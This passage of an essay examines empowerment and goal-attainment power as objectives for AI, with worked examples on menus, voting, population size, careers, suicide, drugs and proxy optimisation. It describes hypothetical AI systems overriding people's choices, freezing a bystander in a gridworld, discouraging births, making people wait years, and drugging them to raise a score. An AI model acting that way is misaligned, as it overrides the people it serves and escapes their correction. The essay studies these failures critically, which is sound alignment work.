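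| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Goal-attainment power is highest when $k$ is about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, which is 6.4 here, so the best menu has 6 dishes. With 20 dishes, the person has roughly as much power as with 2. An empowerment maximiser would keep adding dishes forever, because the dish always depends on what the person picks, even when they pick the wrong one. Effective empowerment has the same fault. If people are equally likely to want each dish, their picks are spread evenly over the menu and carry the full $\log_2 k$ bits, even though some are mistakes.

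The result seems sensible, since most people have faced a menu that is too long. But the number 6 depends heavily on the two parameters. With $\zeta = 1.1$ instead of 2, the best menu has about 64 dishes. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta = 3$, it has about 19.

The example also assumes that all the dishes are on a single list. Suppose the restaurant divides its 20 dishes into five groups of four, and the person picks a group and then a dish, with the same tendency to make mistakes each time. The chance of getting the right dish rises from 28% to 46%, and goal-attainment power rises from 0.65 bits to 2.1, nearly twice the figure for the best single list. An AI with this objective would therefore often do better to organise people's options than to remove them, provided its model of human choice accounted for the effect of grouping.

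### How often the two measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments. Each had 50 situations, and each situation offered eight actions with random chances of leading to five outcomes. The simulated person always picked the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. Empowerment and goal-attainment power (with $\zeta = 1$) ranked about four in five pairs of situations in the same order.

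This test favoured empowerment because every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and because the person understood exactly what each action did. Even then, an AI that changed from one measure to the other would have reversed its preference about a fifth of the time. Real environments contain many useless things to control, so the two measures could disagree much more often there.

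The paper also proves that if a person can reliably reach many different goals, the outcome must reveal a good deal about which goal they were pursuing, and their empowerment must be at least as high as the amount of information revealed. For two equally likely goals, each with a 90% chance of success, empowerment is at least 0.53 bits. But high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reach their goals, as the switchboard example shows.

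### Changing the description

Empowerment and goal-attainment power both depend on how finely the model divides up the world. Suppose each of a person's options comes in ten slightly different versions, such as ten shades of blue for the same car. If the person can choose between the versions perfectly, counting them as different outcomes instead of one raises both scores by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, even though nothing in the person's life has changed.

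If chance picks the shade, empowerment stays the same, because the person's actions don't affect the shade. But if each shade counts as a separate goal and $\zeta = 2$, goal-attainment power falls by 3.3 bits, because the person has only a one-in-ten chance of getting any particular shade. An AI could therefore judge the same person powerful or nearly powerless depending on whether its model distinguishes shades of blue.

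Continuous quantities make the problem worse. A perfectly precise thermostat has infinitely many settings, so it would give its owner infinite empowerment. A dial that covers ten degrees gives about 3.3 bits if we count only whole degrees, and about 6.6 if we count tenths. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a chosen "sensor" determines which parts of the future count, and added noise keeps the total finite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise defines empowerment relative to a "resolution convention". An engineer can choose a sensible convention for a small robot and check the results, but the convention chosen for a superintelligence would determine what it used the world's resources for.

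Heitzig and Potham admit that their list of possible goals can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a separate state. In their 2025 paper, they had warned that goals made of single states would not behave well when the model became more detailed.

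If the AI treated two goals as different only when people cared about the difference, navy and royal blue would count as one goal for most drivers and two for a painter. But as with measures of variety, the AI would then have to know what people value.

### The model of the person and the length of the future

Goal-attainment power also depends on the AI's estimate of how well people choose. Suppose a man has $\beta = 4$, so he chooses much better than the diner, whose $\beta$ is 2. His best menu has about 54 dishes and gives him 3.8 bits. If the AI thinks his $\beta$ is 2, it will offer him 6 dishes and leave him with 2.3 bits. The opposite error is worse, because if the AI thinks the diner's $\beta$ is 4 and offers them 54 dishes, they end up with about $-0.3$ bits, less than they would have with no choice.

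Empowerment can be calculated without estimating how well a person chooses, because it assumes they would make ideal use of their options. This makes it harder for the AI to treat people as incompetent, but it also means the score can include options that no human could ever use.

The model of the person is also not always meant to be accurate. In the 2025 version of their measure, Heitzig and Potham have the AI assume that people expect it to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. They say this assumption is not meant to be realistic. It gives the AI a reason to make promises, because each promise makes the people in its model more confident and so better at reaching their goals. This may be good engineering, but it means the number the AI maximises is partly a tool for steering the AI and only partly a measurement of anyone's power.

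Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead it is measured. Someone in the middle of a closed room, three squares by three, can reach five squares within one step, while someone in a long corridor one square wide can reach only three. The room therefore gives more empowerment, 2.3 bits against 1.6. Within ten steps, the person in the room can still reach only nine squares, or 3.2 bits, while the person in the corridor can reach 21, or 4.4 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment only one step ahead would move people into the closed room.

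In goal-attainment power, the discount factor has a similar effect, which the exponent strengthens. Training as a surgeon might take twelve years. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per year and success is certain, the capability is 0.28, and squaring it gives 0.08. Becoming a surgeon would then add less to the sum than a goal the person has a 30% chance of reaching today. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the squared value is 0.79. No single discount factor fits everyone, because people differ a great deal in how patient they are, and the same person is often more patient at forty than at fifteen.

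### Whose goals are they?

Suppose an AI makes a man want nothing but gambling. His empowerment stays the same if he can still do everything he could do before, because its formula doesn't include goals. His goal-attainment power may not change either. The AI calculates how well he would do as a doctor *if* he wanted to be one, and the manipulation may not change the result, even though he will now never want to be one.

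One advantage of goal-attainment power is that it gives no credit for satisfying the wants people actually have, so an AI maximising it lacks the reason an intent-aligned AI has to simplify those wants. But it doesn't penalise the AI for changing them either. If the AI could gain even slightly by changing the man's wants, for example because gamblers in its model make fewer mistakes, the formula would not count the loss of his own aims against that gain.

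## Whose agency counts when choices conflict?

An AI can't rely on a score for one person's power to decide what to do when two people get in each other's way. If it serves only one of them, the other can lose out even if nobody intends harm. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated people in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They call the harm bystander disempowerment, a fall in one person's empowerment caused by an AI that is helping someone else.

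### A helper and a bystander

Disempower-Grid, the test environment, is a set of five-by-five boards with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each head for their own goal square, which moves to another open square when they reach it. The boxes block both of them. An assistant moves the boxes to help the user, and its training doesn't account for what happens to the bystander.

Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a whole run, when the assistant behaves in manner $\pi$. The disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is

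$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{reference}}) - J_B(\pi_{\text{trained}}).$$

In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. If a bystander's total were 60 bits with the random assistant and 45 bits with the trained one, the trained assistant would have lowered that total by 15 bits.

Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. They tested both kinds at four levels of ability, with 100 random layouts for each level. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

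| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be chance for the two weaker assistants, but not for the two stronger ones. Ability alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm an assistant does. An assistant with more ways to help the user may have less need to obstruct anyone else.

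Yang and colleagues also examined layouts where the bystander lost the most. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull them built a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. The assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

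Their explanation for the 96% is that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The empowerment maximiser assumes that the bystander moves at random when it estimates the user's future, so it has already allowed for those movements and gains less by stopping them. If this is right, a simplification in the user's score protected the bystander, and a more accurate model of the bystander might have given the assistant a reason to freeze them.

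These percentages don't predict how often real assistants would disempower bystanders. The definition counts any loss, however small, so if we apply it as written, an assistant that harmed bystanders as often as it helped them would score about 50%. Rates near 50% are therefore weak evidence, though 96% is hard to explain this way. The baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander trapped counts as disempowering them even if it never touched the box. The program that generates the layouts also deliberately starts the user where boxes can trap them, which makes bottlenecks common. The simulated bystanders never complain, bargain or retaliate, as people would.

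One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the number of goals the user reached. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, but point out that nothing in the problem determines the right weights. Maximising a plain sum will also reduce one person's empowerment whenever doing so increases someone else's by more.

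### Adding up unequal people

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to serve everyone but to care most about those with the least power. They turn each person's goal-attainment power $I_h$ into a penalty that shrinks as the power grows. They then add up the penalties and convert the total back into bits:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The parameter $\xi$, which must be above zero, sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. Suppose $\xi = 1$, and one person has 1 bit of power while another has 3. Their penalties are 1/2 and 1/8, and the combined score is about 0.68. If both have 2 bits, the penalties are 1/4 each and the score is 1. Adding up the bits would give 4 in both cases.

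With $\xi = 1$, someone who can reach $k$ goals for certain has a penalty of $1/k$. Making a second goal reachable for a person who can reach only one cuts the total penalty by 1/2, while making unlimited goals reachable for a person who can already reach a thousand cuts it by 1/1000.

The rule usually, but not always, favours equal shares. Suppose two islanders have enough timber for one boat. A boat gives its owner 3 bits of power, and half a boat is useless. If the AI splits the timber, both have 0 bits and the score is $-1$. If the AI builds one of them a boat, the score is about $-0.17$, so it builds the boat. The rule doesn't determine which islander gets it, because Heitzig and Potham require the score to stay the same if two people swap their amounts of power.

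That requirement has an odd effect over time. Suppose two sisters run a farm in alternate years, and whoever is in charge has 3 bits of power while the other has 1. The AI combines people's power at each moment before it combines the moments, so this scores the same as one sister running the farm for life. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that scores each person's whole life first. With $\xi = 2$ and no discounting, two years of taking turns score 0.36, against $-0.09$ for permanent control by one sister. They kept the original order mostly for practical reasons, including that it gives a score for the present moment.

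### How far should the weakest come first?

Under this rule, some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$, so their penalties add up to 1. If one drops to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1, and the total will exceed 1 however powerful the other becomes. In general, Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for taking away a person's last bit, as long as $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$.

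With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person against one other but not against two. If two others each rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, their combined gain outweighs the third person's loss of their last bit. That is very little protection in a world of 8 billion people, where $\xi$ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last bit against gains to all the others.

But then the AI would refuse almost any bargain. Suppose one person has 1 bit of power and 8 billion others have 2 bits each. With $\xi = 33$, the AI would turn down unlimited power for all 8 billion if the one person would lose a tenth of a bit. With a reliability preference of 2, a person loses roughly this much if all their chances of success fall by 3%. Few people would want an AI to turn down this offer, and the person with 1 bit might not want it to either.

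Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They worry mainly about disempowerment, and very powerful people can usually look after themselves. But the gains of two strangers should not override a right. If the aim is to guarantee everyone some minimum, it would be simpler to write that minimum into the AI's instructions as a limit than to hope that a value of $\xi$ produces it.

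The rule also ignores how people came to have little power. A murderer in a cell may be the least powerful person in town, in which case the AI would help him first. It would keep him locked up only if releasing him would reduce other people's power by enough. Someone who thinks prisons exist purely to protect the public will accept this, but not someone who thinks the murderer deserves his sentence.

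### More people or fewer?

Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given. They say their approach will probably run into problems of population ethics, which asks how to compare populations of different sizes. Simple arithmetic, which they don't do, shows how serious this is. With $\xi = 1$, one person with 2 bits of power gives a score of 2, two such people give 1, and four give 0. Each doubling of the population lowers the score by one bit, and the AI can make up for it only by doubling the number of goals that everyone can reach.

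Changing $\xi$ does not help, because the result follows from two of the axioms: adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged, and reducing anybody's power lowers it. Adding a person with finite power is equivalent to adding an all-powerful person and then reducing their power, so it always lowers the score, however good that person's life is.

An AI with this objective would have a reason to discourage births. Counting the dead at 0 bits removes its incentive to end lives early but strengthens its reason to discourage births, because each new person would eventually add the full penalty of 1 for as long as the AI kept counting. If the list includes possible people before they are born, the AI would instead try to bring them all into existence, because a child who goes from 0 bits to 2 at birth reduces the penalty from 1 to 1/4. The same formula can therefore favour a very small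 population or a very large one, depending on whom an engineer includes in the list.

If an AI maximises the sum of people's power, creating more people who have any power at all always raises the total. Eight billion people with 10 bits each have 80 billion bits, but 100 billion people with 1 bit each have 100 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a very similar result about well-being the "repugnant conclusion". Maximising the average instead removes the incentive to add people just to raise the total, but gives the AI a reason to prevent the birth of anyone whose power would be below average.

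In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell accepts part of this. He thinks an AI that empowered a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, and that one that empowered humanity in general would be less likely to. He also finds it plausible that such an AI would want people to upload their minds to computers and would reduce the biological population. He sees this as continuing a trend in rich countries. But couples in those countries mostly decide for themselves to have fewer children, whereas a superintelligence with a reason to reduce births could ensure that they had fewer.

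### Animals, copies and other minds

The list also has to specify what kinds of beings count. Cannell answers "maybe yes" for animals, aliens and even the dead, depending on how broadly the AI recognises agency. In a comment on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023), he suggested empowering all agents in the world, weighting each roughly by the evidence that it is an agent. He thinks human altruism works something like this, which would explain why children sometimes feel sorry for objects.

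This has the advantage that the AI needs no definition of "human", which might become outdated as people alter their bodies and minds. But evidence of agency is a poor guide to who deserves help. A newborn baby shows less of it than a large company, and Cannell counts companies as agents. A superintelligence would show more of it than any human, so an AI that followed the weights might give most of its help to other AIs, which would defeat the purpose of the proposal.

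Giving a being a small weight can also change the result a great deal when the AI prioritises the weak. Suppose Heitzig and Potham's list contains a hundred people with 10 bits each and one hen with half a bit, and $\xi = 1$. The hen's penalty is about 0.71, while the people's penalties total only 0.10, so the AI would spend most of its effort on the hen. If the hen had a hundredth of a person's weight, her penalty would be 0.007 and the people would come first. Nobody knows what the right weight is, or even how many bits a hen has, and Byrnes, Cannell's critic, had no idea how somebody would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

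Under this rule, putting very powerful posthumans on the list makes little difference, because their penalties are close to zero. The choice matters for weak beings, such as animals, infants and perhaps simple digital minds.

Digital minds could also be copied. If every copy counts as a person and the AI divides resources equally, a man who makes nine copies of himself gets ten shares between them, while his neighbour gets one. The AI could count all ten as one person, but after twenty years of separate lives they might have different friends, jobs and opinions, and each would still have only a tenth of a person's claim. It could forbid copying, but that would take away an option.

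In a comment, Cannell sketches another way to set the weights, based on how much people care about each other. He compares it to PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by which other pages linked to them. This would respect people's altruism, but it would give very little weight to a lonely person, who may need help more than anyone.

*Reaction* proposes widening options for as many beings as possible. Its most basic aim is the diversity of states in the universe, and it lists empowering others as the least fundamental of four layers. An AI that followed this order might protect a rare ecosystem even if this greatly harmed the people who live in it.

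### When people care how others live

People also have preferences about each other's private lives. Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this can make it impossible both to respect private choices and to give people what they all want. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One is a prude, who would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The other, whom Sen calls lewd, would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude having to. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

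If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, it seems that the prude should decide, and he prefers that nobody read it. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man should decide, and he prefers to read it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so every outcome violates one of these principles. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid this conflict if it works for every possible set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences, and gives each of at least two people the final say over a private choice of their own.

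An AI that ignores what people want can avoid the contradiction by dropping the unanimity requirement. It lets each man decide about his own reading, so the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer that the prude read it and the lewd man didn't. They could agree to swap, but somebody would have to enforce the agreement, and the AI might object to people signing away their choices.

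Goal-attainment power doesn't distinguish private matters from others. The prude can have the goal "Nobody reads this book" as well as "I don't read this book." The AI could increase the prude's power by giving him control over the lewd man's bookshelf, though this would somewhat reduce the lewd man's power. To rule that out, somebody has to exclude goals about other people's private lives, which means deciding what is private. Soareverix left the same problem open when he gave everyone a domain without saying where it ends. Even giving each man a private simulated world would not satisfy the prude, who objects to the lewd man's reading wherever it happens.

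### Ruling together

People usually value having a joint say in collective decisions, such as who governs or whether to go to war. But Heitzig and Potham's score depends only on what individuals can achieve, and one voter can achieve almost nothing.

Their formula can even favour abolishing elections, although they don't discuss the case. Suppose 1,000,001 people vote on two policies, and each voter's possible goals are that one policy wins or that the other does. The formula averages over everything the other voters might want, which here makes their votes like coin tosses. A voter then gets the policy they want about 50.04% of the time. With a reliability preference of 2, this gives each voter about $-1$ bit. If the AI cancels the vote and imposes a policy it chose in advance, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so each voter's score rises to 0 bits, which the formula counts as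 more power.

Small groups do better. If three people vote, each gets what they want three times in four and has 0.17 bits, which beats an imposed decision. With five people, each has about $-0.08$ bits, and the AI would again prefer to decide for them. With a lower reliability preference, voting would still beat an imposed decision in somewhat larger groups. But the axioms require that preference to be above 1, and for any such value a large enough electorate scores worse than an imposed decision.

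In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could also score what groups can achieve together. The million voters can jointly bring about either policy, so they have 1 bit as a group, which they would lose if the AI decided for them. This is an improvement, but thirty people can form more than a billion groups, and somebody would have to decide which of them count, including whether to count cartels and lynch mobs as well as nations and trade unions.

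A group's score also leaves out how its members make decisions. Cannell wondered whether an AI could treat everyone as a single coordinated agent and empower that agent. A dictatorship would then score as high as a democracy if it could do all the same things.

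## Which choices would an agency maximiser take away?

An agency maximiser can also conflict with the person whose agency it tries to increase. Many choices that people care about leave them with fewer options afterwards, and some leave them with none. Even an AI that pursued its measure faithfully, without tricking anyone, would have a reason to prevent those choices.

### Four careers

Suppose Jill can become a teacher, a nurse, an engineer or a farmer, but must keep whichever career she picks for life. Before she picks, she has 2 bits of power. Afterwards she has 0, because only one of the four careers is still possible. An AI that maximised her open options would therefore make her wait, and it would do so every year for the same reason, so she would never start a career.

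Something similar happened when *AvE* (2020) trained an AI copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft and gave it a bonus for keeping the pilot's empowerment high. People landed significantly more often with a copilot trained with a small bonus than with one trained without a bonus. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

Cannell thinks the result doesn't generalise, because the game is short. He argues that a far-sighted copilot would land if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do after landing. He is right that deadlines give even an option-counting AI a reason to let people choose. But a superintelligence could remove many deadlines. Cannell expects people to become potentially immortal, in which case Jill would have no deadline for deciding.

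Goal-attainment power does better, because it depends on what the AI will actually let people do. If the AI never lets Jill start a career, she can't reach any of the four, so they add nothing to her score. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their AI may delay an irreversible act but will eventually obey. Their formal result applies to an AI that commits itself in advance and is perfectly impatient, meaning it counts only the power people have at that moment.

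A patient AI could make Jill wait a long time. Suppose she is 18, her discount factor is 0.95 per year, and the reliability preference is 2. If the AI promises that she may choose in $n$ years, her power today is

$$I = \log_2\left(4 \times 0.95^{2n}\right) \approx 2 - 0.15n \text{ bits}.$$

Each extra year of waiting slightly lowers Jill's power in the years before the choice, but it also postpones the drop to 0 bits. If the AI weights all years equally and we set $\xi$ and $\eta$ to 1, the best promise is a 13-year wait, so she starts her career at 31. Even an AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would make her wait ten years. The promise has to be binding, because an AI that could reconsider when she was 31 would repeat the calculation and choose another 13-year wait.

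Both measures also leave out the value of having done something. Once Jill is an engineer, both give her 0 bits, just as they would if an official had assigned her the job. A real career leaves other choices open, so she would lose fewer bits, but the AI would still have a reason to keep her half-qualified for the other three jobs.

### Dying and sleeping

A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. She asked how an AI that maximised her empowerment would react. Cannell answered that it would never want her to give up, though by then she might be powerful enough to ignore its wishes. She replied that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the design had failed.

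Cannell also argued that any fully successful AI would prevent suicide. His example is Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray gives him a tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would want the AI to stop him, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. This is convincing for Bob and for many people in despair, but much less so for someone who has no illness to cure and has simply had enough of life. Cannell would still have the AI stop her, because most possible versions of a person want to live and most other people want them to. But this allows the preferences of versions of her who never existed to override her own.

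Many people think the decision to seek help in dying belongs to the person whose life it is. *rethinking assisted dying* describes a 1996 court case in which doctors and terminally ill patients claimed a constitutional right to assistance in dying. Six prominent American philosophers intervened on their side, including John Rawls and Robert Nozick, who came from very different traditions. The Supreme Court rejected the claim the next year.

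Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to provide the means of self-harm only to people who most probably won't use them. A simple case shows what this could mean for a right to die. Suppose a man can reach eight goals for certain, and the right to die would add a ninth. It would raise his power from 3 bits to 3.17, but he would have 0 bits if he used it. Let $p$ be the chance that he does. If we compare the penalties at a single later moment, the AI grants the right only if

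$$\frac{1-p}{9} + p < \frac{1}{8},$$

which means that $p$ must be below 1 in 64. People who didn't want to die would have the right, and people who did would not.

Cannell suggests that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides, because each would hardly change the total. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a similar result if the AI only softly maximises it. With $\xi = 1$ and eight billion people with 10 bits each, the penalties add up to about 7.8 million, and one death adds about 1. That changes the score by less than a millionth of a bit, so the AI would be almost as likely to allow the death as to prevent it, even if the death were a murder.

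Sleep is an easier case. Empowerment over the next hour is zero for someone who sleeps through it. Goal-attainment power barely falls, because a sleeping woman can still become an engineer after she wakes up. But she could finish her training sooner if she never slept, so a strict maximiser would abolish sleep if it could do so safely. Most people would welcome a pill that let them skip a night's sleep, but they would be less pleased if an AI woke them from a nap.

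### Drugs and fences

Soareverix wanted people to be free from addiction because addiction reduces agency, and thought the AI should step in when someone had lost control. Defenders of empowerment argue more generally that the AI would take away a choice only if making it would eliminate more choices later. A fence at the top of a staircase stops people from jumping down the stairs, but a fatal fall would remove far more options than the fence does. A ban on a dangerously addictive drug works in the same way.

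The defence depends on people making mistakes. Someone who always made ideal use of her options would never fall down the stairs, and she could try heroin once and stop. The fence and the ban would remove some of her options without benefiting her. Empowerment is measured assuming ideal use, so both would usually lower it. To justify them, the AI needs a model of human irrationality.

One defender denied this, arguing that the AI only needs to know more about the world than the person does. A small child doesn't understand what a fall would do, and the AI does, so it puts up the fence. This argument works when the person doesn't know the consequences, and John Stuart Mill allowed something similar for adults in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the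 bridge is only risky, Mill thought we should warn him and let him decide.

Many people who take addictive drugs already know the risk. Suppose a woman drinks every evening. She may want to drink and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to stop and have trouble doing so. Her drinking fits both descriptions, and to decide between them the AI has to know what she wants, which it can't learn by studying alcohol.

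A goal-agnostic AI can base its decisions only on probabilities. Suppose a drug would add a ninth goal for the man with eight, but addiction would leave him with 1 bit. By the same comparison as before, the AI would ban the drug if his chance of addiction were above 1 in 28, however much he enjoyed the drug and even if he accepted the risk. Wine would fail this test if more than one drinker in 28 became that badly addicted, and dangerous sports could fail a similar one.

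This is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Many people would accept it for heroin, but the measure applies to every risky pleasure, so someone would have to decide which ones the AI should leave alone.

### Promises, children and savings

A binding promise removes an option, but it can create others. Suppose Jill can buy a house only if a bank believes she will repay the loan. Once she has the house, cancelling the debt might help her more than it hurt the bank's owners, so a short-sighted AI would cancel it. A far-sighted AI would realise nobody would lend to her neighbours afterwards, so it would make her repay the loan.

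That reasoning doesn't protect commitments whose purpose is to close off options. Another commenter on Cannell's essay gave the example of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree during a protest. The protest works because they can't easily leave, so an AI that cut the ropes would restore their options and ruin the protest. Many couples also marry partly to stop keeping their options open.

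Having a child is even harder to undo. A young couple without children can usually still have a child next year, so an AI that counted open options would advise them to wait until their fertility was about to end. If it could preserve their fertility forever, it would advise them to wait forever. Cannell points out that children usually share their parents' interests and can help them live longer. This gives the AI a reason to favour children, but few parents would say it was why they had them. Counting options also ignores how parents' goals change, such as when a mother comes to care far more about her daughter than about the options she lost.

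Spending savings is a milder case, because people can often earn the money again. To keep the AI from always favouring saving, Cannell suggests that it could discount the future at the same rate as the person it serves. That seems sensible for someone who expects to live to 85. But he also argues that people discount the future partly because they will die, and that discount rates will fall as lives get longer. An immortal person could always wait for their savings to double again, which takes about 14 years at 5% a year.

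### Is giving up agency part of agency?

Soareverix noticed that the objective seems to contradict itself, because dying reduces a person's agency but so does a ban on dying. He hoped that people could reduce their own agency if they wanted to. Measuring agency by a person's options resolves the contradiction unhelpfully, because the score rises when they have the option to give up agency and falls when they use it.

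Mill discussed the extreme case of a man who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law was right not to enforce the sale, writing that freedom cannot require that the man be "free not to be free". We usually leave a man's choices to him out of respect for his liberty, but this man gives up all future use of his liberty, so that reason no longer applies.

A maximiser could use the same argument against suicide and, less strongly, against a mortgage. Mill did not go that far. He thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, but that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. For a maximiser, slavery and a mortgage differ only in how many bits of agency they remove. Yet slavery also puts a person in somebody else's power, which neither sleep nor death does. If domination is what makes the sale wrong, we can refuse to enforce it and still let a woman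 choose to die after 500 years.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster examined cases where giving up options is rational. His example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens even though their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. This temporarily removes most of his options, but lets him hear the song and survive. A far-sighted agency maximiser would help Ulysses restrain himself, and would also help a gambler who asked every casino to turn him away.

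But some people bind themselves without wanting more options later. Suppose a woman gives up meat for moral reasons, still craves it, and asks the AI to make it disgust her. She would lose an option and gain no other. The AI would let people give up agency only if they would end up with more of it, so it would remove an addict's craving but refuse her request, even if she had thought about it for years.

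### Consent, waiting periods and rights

The commenter who imagined living for 500 years wanted a superintelligence to follow the rule "never without my permission". It could offer to empower people, but they could refuse, so she could turn down another century of life. The rule doesn't settle which permission counts when people change their minds. Ulysses gives one order before he hears the Sirens and the opposite order while he listens. If the AI follows the latest order, nobody can commit themselves in advance, but if it follows the earliest, a man's decisions at 20 can override what he wants at 60. The rule also needs an exception for people who can't answer, such as a man who has collapsed in the street, and then the AI has to guess what he would want.

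A waiting period helps to separate impulses from settled wishes. If half of the people with an impulsive wish to die lost it each month, only one in 32 of them would still ask to die after five months, while everyone with a settled wish would. But people who are suffering would have to endure the wait, and a patient with six weeks to live could never qualify. Jill's 13 years also show why the AI shouldn't set the length of the wait by its own score. Someone has to weigh the mistakes prevented against the suffering prolonged, and the score includes neither.

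The strongest protection would be a right to make certain irreversible choices, which the AI could not override however much agency it expected to save. A strict maximiser would still have a reason to talk people out of those choices. Steiner suggested that an empowerment maximiser might try to convince someone who wanted to die that life was worth living. A good friend would do that too, but a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to succeed every time.

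Engineers could try to remove the incentive by freezing the score, so that someone who voluntarily gives up options still counts as having them. Jill would then keep her 2 bits after becoming an engineer. But consider a man who has 10 bits at 50 and would have only 3 at 80. If he chose to die at 50, he would count as having 10 forever, so the AI would gain by encouraging him to die. A better rule would give him the score he would have had if he had chosen to live. The AI would then gain nothing from either choice, but it would have to predict how his life would have gone and judge whether his choice was really voluntary.

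A right of this kind should cover only what people give up on their own behalf. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster stressed that constitutions often bind people other than those who write them. If one generation voted to hand all decisions to a superintelligence permanently, the vote would mostly bind people who had not yet been born.

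## How could the score rise while people lose control?

The AI that made Jill wait 13 years for a career was at least keeping real options open for her. But the score is a proxy, and every proxy omits something, so a strong optimiser could also raise it in ways that leave people with less control than they had before.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things a proxy omits. In it, a person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's instructions mention only some of them, and all the features compete for limited resources. As long as an unmentioned feature is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. So if the robot ever settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature will be at its minimum.

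Their example is a website that ranks posts. The owner cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The owner does best when each value is 5, for a total of 20. Starting from that split, an algorithm that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero. Its score would rise from 10 to 14.1 while the owner's total fell from 20 to 14.1. From a worse starting point, the owner would gain at first and lose later, so early results could be misleading.

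Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can grow without limit. This happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction is impossible or bad for the person, and if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Measures of agency omit a great deal, including where people's aims come from. The theorem doesn't show that an agency maximiser would destroy everything these measures omit, because the AI may be able to leave some of it alone without lowering its score. The danger is greatest where changing or removing something omitted would raise the score.

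"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes two ways to repair a goal that leaves out things people care about. The robot can leave the unmentioned features as they are, which is difficult when nobody has a list of them, or a person can keep revising the instructions. In the paper's model, revision works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't hinder the revisions. A superintelligence might act far too fast for this, and an agency maximiser might also change the person who does the revising.

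Heitzig and Potham cite this danger as a reason for soft maximisation, but soft maximisation gives little protection against a trick that scores far higher than honest plans. Suppose the AI can choose between one trick and a million honest plans that all score the same, and its soft-maximisation parameter is 1. If the trick scores 5 bits higher than each honest plan, the AI chooses it about one time in 31,000. If the trick scores 30 bits higher, the AI chooses it more than 99.9% of the time.

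### Changing the person

Goal-attainment power rises when people make fewer mistakes, so an AI can raise it by changing people. In their model, Heitzig and Potham let a person's rationality depend on the situation, and they point out that this gives the AI a reason to create situations in which people are more rational.

If a diner is choosing from 20 dishes, raising their rationality parameter from 2 to 4 increases their chance of getting the right one from 28% to 74%, and their power from 0.65 bits to 3.5. The AI could do this by printing a clearer menu and making sure the diner has slept, or by giving them a drug that stops them hesitating. If both methods raise the parameter equally, the formula gives no reason to prefer the menu.

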